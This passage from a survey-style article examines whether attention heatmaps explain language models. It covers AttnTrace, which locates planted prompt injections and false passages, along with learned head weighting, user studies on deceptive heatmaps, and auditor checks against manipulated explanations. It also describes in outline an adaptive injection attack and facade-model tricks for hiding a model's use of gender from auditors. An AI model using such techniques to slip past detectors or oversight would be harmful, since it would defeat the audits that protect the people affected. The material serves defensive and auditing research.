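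Abdelhalim and colleagues also found that by the middle layers, the representation at a position no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as the original word's embedding. They conclude that later attention maps can't show relations between words. They are right that the representations mix, but a representation can change direction and still identify its word. Brunner and colleagues recovered most of the original tokens from BERT's last layer.

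The attention part of *LLMs Explain't* gives no figures, names no model except BERT, and doesn't report whether the disturbances changed the model's outputs. It is therefore a warning about judging attention maps by eye, and doesn't show whether undisturbed weights predict anything.

### Tracing an output to a passage

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights to find text that an attacker has planted in the documents a language model reads, a practical security task with a known right answer. The planted text may give the model instructions (prompt injection) or false information (knowledge corruption). After the model has produced a bad output, someone has to find this text among thousands of words.

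The simplest approach averages the attention from the output tokens to each token of a passage over all heads and layers, then averages the results over the passage's tokens. AttnTrace instead averages over only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, and it repeats the calculation 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages.

The second change reduces competition between passages for attention. If five planted passages all support the same answer, the model may spread its attention over them. In the extreme case, $m$ tokens have identical keys, and softmax gives them equal weights of at most $1/m$. With only 40% of the passages present, two of the five planted ones remain on average, and each can receive more attention.

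The table shows what percentage of the five highest-ranked passages were planted, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. The first three datasets contain prompt injections and the last three contain false information.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 33 | 13 |
| Leave-one-out | 17 | 21 | 19 | 24 | 27 | 34 |
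| Each passage on its own | 94 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 77 | 74 |
| TracLLM | 94 | 96 | 98 | 89 | 80 | 78 |
| Average attention | 77 | 72 | 81 | 87 | 75 | 84 |
| AT2 (learned weighting of heads) | 87 | 86 | 95 | 66 | 66 | 60 |
| AttnTrace | 99 | 96 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 89 |

On the datasets with false information, where about one passage in ten was planted, even the plain average put planted passages in 75 to 87% of the top places. It did far better than both the gradient and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out fails here because removing one of five equivalent passages changes little. Processing the weights raised the figure further, by 20 percentage points on HotpotQA. TracLLM, an earlier method from the same group, runs the model on many combinations of passages and took 135 seconds per HotpotQA question, compared with 8 for AttnTrace.

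The prompt injections are a weaker test of attention, because running the model on each passage alone and measuring the probability of the bad output worked almost as well as AttnTrace. It also took about a fifth of the time on MuSiQue. Attention made a larger difference with the false information.

The passages that AttnTrace finds cause the bad outputs. In a version of the MuSiQue test with three planted instructions, the attack succeeded 77% of the time, but 1% of the time after Wang and colleagues removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest.

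This success doesn't carry over to heatmaps of single words. Wang and colleagues found that the attention within a passage tends to gather on a few tokens, such as full stops, and they suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. A word-by-word heatmap would then highlight a full stop. This does no harm when attention is measured over whole passages, because the information is still inside the passage it came from. This is probably the main reason attention works better for passages than for words.

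They also trace the outputs of closed models such as GPT-5, whose attention weights they can't see. They give the text and GPT-5's output to Llama-3.1-8B and read Llama's attention instead. On MuSiQue, removing the top five passages lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This shows that Llama's attention can pick out the text that accounts for another model's output, which is useful to an investigator, but it can't be evidence about GPT-5's own attention.

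An attacker who knows about AttnTrace might write text that controls the model while attracting little attention. Wang and colleagues tried this by optimising a string of tokens at the start or end of a planted text. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time, but AttnTrace ranked the planted text first in every successful case. Pruthi and colleagues could push attention away from the words that mattered because they controlled the model's training, which seems much easier than doing it by changing only the text.

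### Learning which heads to trust

An average over all heads treats a head that copies answers the same as one that always attends to the first token. The method called AT2 in the table gives each head its own coefficient. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, score a piece of text $s$ as

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

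where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention mass that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the output, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient.

In a made-up model with two attention heads, the first gives 0.6 of its attention to the passage with the answer and 0.1 to an irrelevant passage. The second gives 0.1 to the passage with the answer and 0.8 to the irrelevant one. If the heads are averaged, the irrelevant passage scores higher, 0.45 to 0.35. If the first head is multiplied by a coefficient of 1 and the second by 0.1 before they are added, the passage with the answer scores higher, 0.61 to 0.18.

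To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random halves of the text from the model and recorded how likely it then was to produce its original output. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and chose the coefficients that best predicted the results. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once. Scoring a new text then takes less than half as long as a single run.

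On new texts, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text better than average attention or gradients did for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It did about as well as a method that has to remove parts of each new text repeatedly. Average attention did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Since AT2 did better, that model's attention weights did contain the information, but averaging over the heads hid it. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of three field goals from a report of an American football game. One head attended to the three numbers in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

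The pruning test by Zhang and colleagues gives an independent comparison. When they deleted the 90% of tokens that AT2 scored lowest, their 14-billion-parameter model was right 56% of the time, which puts AT2 between gradient length and ABO.

In the AttnTrace comparison, however, AT2 did better than the plain average on prompt injections and much worse on false information. Wang and colleagues suggest that different tasks depend on different heads, so coefficients learned on one task may not suit another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained for the task, but they did not test on planted false information. Before using AT2 on a new kind of text, an analyst should remove some of that text and check that the scores predict how the model's output changes.

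AT2 also adds up the effects of separate pieces of text, so it can't represent cases where two passages matter only in combination. It counts only direct attention from the output tokens to each piece. If the model first moves a fact to a later position in the prompt, such as a token in the question, the output tokens attend to that position instead, and AT2 scores the passage that supplied the fact too low.

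## Whether people are deceived, and what an auditor can check

A manipulated attention heatmap can hide a model's use of gender from people who are looking for it, but the direct evidence comes from only three people, all graduate students who knew nothing about the research. Pruthi and colleagues showed them short biographies, a BiLSTM's prediction of whether each biography described a surgeon or another kind of physician, and a heatmap of the model's attention weights.

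The students judged 50 biographies for each of three models. One model had ordinary attention, one was trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to make its attention differ from the ordinary weights, and one was trained with a penalty on attention to gender words. All three were about 96% accurate. For each biography, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

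| Attention | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to differ from the ordinary weights | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalised on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

The drop from 66% to 0% is too large to be explained by which biographies the students happened to see. Their answers also agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.97 out of 1), as we would expect if each student just checked whether the heatmap highlighted a gender word. The study is therefore good evidence that people take a heatmap at face value, but it can't show how often a professional auditor would do so.

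The trust ratings are much weaker evidence. The three students' ratings add up to 9 for ordinary attention and 8 for penalised attention, so one student choosing one step lower would explain the difference. The rating of 1.00 is clearer, because all three students must have chosen the lowest value. The model rated 1.00 usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, whereas the penalised model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", so people apparently trust a misleading heatmap only if it looks plausible.

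Students who answered "no" said they had "no reason to suspect" an influence of gender, which is weaker than believing that there was none. No one knows the right answer for each biography, either. The model may have needed gender words for only a few biographies in every hundred, so many of the "no" answers could have been correct.

### A false label with a supporting heatmap

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) tested a cruder deception on more people. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 140 after removing those who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer. Each participant saw 25 film reviews, each with a label (positive or negative) and a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. Some reviews had the classifier's own label. For the rest, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that best supported the false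 one.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct. The average was 3.74 for true labels and 3.58 for false ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but surprisingly small, given that participants could read the reviews. No group saw the labels without heatmaps, so the results don't show whether the heatmaps persuaded people or participants tended to agree with any label.

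### How honest heatmaps mislead

Developers can also mislead themselves with heatmaps that nobody has manipulated. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words coloured at random, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to a sentiment model. Because the colours were random, any consistent effect of the words themselves on the ratings was a misreading.

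Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the heatmaps as intended. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words cover a larger coloured area. Words expressing strong sentiment got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Readers like this would discount a highlighted full stop even if the model had used it.

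Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, but the effect of sentiment did not reappear with integrated gradients. Showing the scores as bars above the words, instead of colours behind them, removed the effect of word length but left most of the other effects in place. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that the surrounding words also affect how people interpret a word's score.

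People also prefer explanations that resemble their own reasons. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two convolutional classifiers of film reviews. One learned its attention weights in the ordinary way. The other had supervised attention, which means that its training also used sentences people had marked as reasons for the label. Crowdworkers saw the three highest-weighted sentences from each model and chose the set that better supported the label. These are the results for 166 reviews that both models had classified correctly:

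| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised or ordinary attention | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Ordinary attention or random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

Supervised attention also raised accuracy, from 88.5% to 90.0%. But the crowdworkers judged whether the sentences supported the label, which tests plausibility. Strout and colleagues also looked at a few reviews that both models got wrong. The supervised model tended to highlight sentences that supported its mistake, while the ordinary model more often highlighted evidence for the correct label. They warn that this sample is too small to support a conclusion. If the pattern is real, supervised attention could make errors harder for an honest developer to notice.

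Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations help people predict when a model will be right. They divided 180 students into nine groups, eight of which each saw a different kind of explanation for a model that classified bird photographs. The five groups shown heatmaps did not predict the model's successes and failures significantly better than the group shown no explanation. People did better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on changes to the image that would have led to a different answer.

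The title is too broad, because none of the five heatmap methods displayed attention weights. Akula and Zhu used "attention" to refer to methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad, and they tested these only on images. With about 20 people in each group, they could also have missed a moderate benefit. The study is still a reason to doubt that a heatmap gives people a usable understanding of a model, even if the heatmap's scores are faithful.

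A developer who reads a heatmap correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *GECOBench* (2024) tests saliency methods on texts in which researchers control gender by changing the pronouns. It reports that gender bias affects the scores, and that developers can't tell whether a suspicious score comes from a biased model or from some other artefact of the data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that explanations of single predictions can't be useful for arbitrarily complex models. The proof also applies when honest developers debug their own models.

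### An auditor's checks on a biased occupation classifier

Suppose an employer uses an occupation classifier trained on biased biographies. Its developer says it ignores gender, and the heatmaps seem to confirm this. The table lists several checks an auditor can run and whether each would reveal the model's use of gender under three manipulations. "Yes" and "no" mark results that Pruthi and colleagues or Wang and colleagues measured, in some cases on the related task of identifying a person's gender. "Probably" marks an inference from how the manipulation works.

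| Check | Attention penalty, embedding model | Attention penalty, BiLSTM | Facade model merged with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap gender words and compare outputs | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Set attention on gender words to zero | Yes | No | Probably, if done in every layer |
| Measure the vectors of gender words | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Gradient or SmoothGrad | Probably | Probably | No |
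| Integrated gradients | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| LIME or SHAP | Probably | Probably | Probably |

An auditor can swap the gender words in each biography, such as "she" for "he" and "Ms." for "Mr.", run the model on both versions, and count how often the prediction changes. All the gender words in a text have to change together, because a single unchanged one could be enough for the model to detect the original gender. The check uses only the model's outputs, so neither a penalty on attention nor a facade can hide the result.

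It doesn't take many biographies either. If swapping changes a share $\epsilon$ of all predictions, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen biographies reveals this is

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n$$

With 300 randomly chosen biographies, the auditor has a 95% chance of detecting an effect that changes only 1% of predictions. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) use this kind of testing as their baseline and point out that it works for any kind of model.

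Counting changed predictions is better than comparing accuracy, which shows only the net effect. In the experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower without gender words. Among 1,000 biographies, that drop could mean that 43 predictions became wrong and 17 became right, so 60 people received a different prediction. The auditor should also compare the predicted probabilities, since gender may shift many of them without changing the label.

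Swapping a single word can also prove that an explanation is false. Schneider and colleagues show that if the swap changes the prediction, an explanation that gives the differing word no influence in either text can't be right. *NoMatterXAI* (2024) describes a user study on conveying such results to non-experts. Participants read a summary of what happened when every gender word in 500 texts was changed, then ranked models by bias. They needed some basic understanding of bias to do the task.

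Swapping words misses clues that the auditor didn't think to change, such as a first name or a women's college. A dishonest developer could also train a model to behave differently when it detects test inputs, as Slack and colleagues did to mislead LIME and SHAP. This should be harder when the auditor swaps words instead of deleting them, because a biography with "he" in place of "she" still reads naturally.

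Setting attention to zero exposes manipulation in the embedding model but not in the BiLSTM, whose encoder has already copied the information to neighbouring positions. A drop in accuracy is therefore informative, but unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out manipulation.

In BERT, the auditor has to block attention to the gender words from every other position in every layer. Blocking it only in the last layer would leave the information that earlier layers have already moved to other positions. Blocking it in every layer has much the same effect as deleting the words, so an auditor gains little over swapping them, which needs no access to the model's internals.

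An auditor can compare the embedding model's vectors for gender words with those in an ordinarily trained model and see that they are longer. This check fails for the BiLSTM, which doesn't need longer vectors.

A facade leaves a different trace. Wang and colleagues merged each linear layer of the original model, $W_{\text{orig}}$, with the corresponding layer of the facade, $W_g$, into one matrix:

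$$\begin{bmatrix} W_{\text{orig}} & 0 \\ 0 & W_g \end{bmatrix}$$

The representations in BERT-base have 768 entries and those in the facade have 256. A square weight matrix in the merged model therefore has 1,024 rows and columns, and 37.5% of its entries are zero, which an auditor would easily notice. But the developer can shuffle the rows and columns and add a little noise to the zeros. In preliminary experiments, these changes did not affect the model's output. Wang and colleagues did not study how well the changes would hide the facade from an auditor who deliberately searched for many near-zero entries.

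An auditor can compare explanation methods that work in different ways. The penalty on attention doesn't target gradients, so gradients would probably still reveal the model's use of gender words. With the facade, only integrated gradients still ranked gender pronouns above the average word, so an auditor who also ran plain gradients and SmoothGrad would see a conflict worth investigating. But integrated gradients may not always be enough, because with the facade they gave misleading results far more often on the sentiment task once the original model's gradients were smaller. Nobody tried that version on the occupation classifier.

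LIME and SHAP should also expose the facade, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. They advise using several methods that are as different as possible.

Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with a model, since established methods often disagree about ordinary models too. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that they also differ in their biases toward certain words and positions. When two methods disagree about how much the word "she" matters, the auditor should replace the word and check whether the model's output changes.

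### Why retraining gives an ambiguous answer

An auditor might try to remove a manipulation by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, or by distilling it, which means training a new model to copy its outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that both procedures also change the model being examined. If the heatmap then shifts from stop words to pronouns, the old heatmap may have been deceptive, or it may have been accurate and the retrained model may have started to use pronouns.

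Distillation has this problem because many models can give nearly the same outputs for different reasons. A copy could learn to recognise surgeons by their pronouns even if the original relied on the names of operations. A heatmap that stays the same after a little fine-tuning isn't conclusive either, since a facade might still be in place.

Schneider and colleagues trained 35 small models of different designs to imitate a classifier's reported decisions, then compared the provider's heatmaps with those of the imitations. If the provider's heatmaps differ from the average much more than the imitations' heatmaps differ from one another, something may be wrong. The method detected even small omissions of words from the heatmaps, without access to the original model. It found random distortions reliably only when they were fairly strong, and detection became harder when the imitations varied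 more. An unusual heatmap isn't proof that something is wrong, but the auditor can use it to choose which words to swap when testing the original model.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

Bordt and colleagues argue that an audit shouldn't rely on the developer's explanations at all. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and an explanation has to be true to serve these purposes. But they argue that a complicated model has no single true account of how much each input mattered, so an examiner has no principled basis for objecting to the one the developer chooses.

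Their experiments used tables of data. In a dataset of credit applicants, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each describing a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one model also worked for another, even when both models had made the same decision. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. A developer could therefore get a different explanation by choosing another model of similar accuracy.

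To check that explanations match the decisions, an examiner must be able to query the model. Bordt and colleagues say that examiners who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This approach suits the occupation classifier, where swapping gender words reveals more than any heatmap the developer might supply.

Yadav and colleagues offer the best reply, with a proof that explanations can make an audit much cheaper. Suppose a model approves an applicant when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive. The nearest point $x'$ at which the decision changes satisfies

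$$x - x' = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The difference between the two points is a multiple of the model's weights, so if its entry for gender isn't zero, the model uses gender. The auditor learns this from one query.

The proof covers only linear models. It also assumes that the provider answers truthfully and uses a method both sides agreed on beforehand, which removes most of the freedom that worries Bordt and colleagues. Even under these assumptions, an honest explanation can make gender look negligible. In the manipulated loan model that Anders and colleagues describe, gender would account for less than a thousandth of the length of the change, so a rounded report could omit it.

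Other explanations help an auditor less. Yadav and colleagues also studied anchors, each of which describes a region of inputs that all get the same prediction. In the worst case, a truthful anchor reveals no more than the prediction itself, but in their experiments typical anchors reduced the number of queries an audit needed.

It is also hard to verify that a provider is truthful. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that auditors who collect many decisions and explanations and check them for consistency can need an impractically large number of queries when the data have many dimensions. The difficulty depends largely on how local the explanations are. If each one applies only to a tiny region of inputs, an auditor will rarely find two that should agree.

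Disclosing the procedure doesn't fully solve the problem either. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a provider who secretly selects explanations that never mention sex, relationship or marital status. The provider can disclose a different, legitimate-looking rule that would have selected the same explanations for every case the auditor examines. The auditor can confirm that the explanations fit the stated rule, but not that the provider used it.

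Explanations can still be useful to an auditor who produces them independently. Swapping words works only if the auditor already suspects those words, but the auditor can use a heatmap to find others to test, such as the name of a hospital. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them.

### What the law asks for

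Bordt and colleagues also examined what European law required in 2022. Under Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that make certain automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When the law permits such a decision, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

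In the GDPR, only Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation" of a particular decision, and recitals are not binding the way articles are. Bordt and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contains no general right to an explanation, and none of the provisions they discuss requires a heatmap. Official guidance at the time called for a simple account of the reasons or criteria behind a decision, not necessarily the full algorithm.

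Their analysis of the EU's AI Act covers a draft that would have required high-risk systems, including some used in employment, to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret the output. In the draft, "users" meant the organisations that deploy the system, such as employers, not job applicants. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so this analysis can't establish what the final text requires.

Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself. An auditor who can only query a model can still swap words in the input or use LIME and SHAP, but needs the model's parameters to compute gradients, block attention or inspect vectors.
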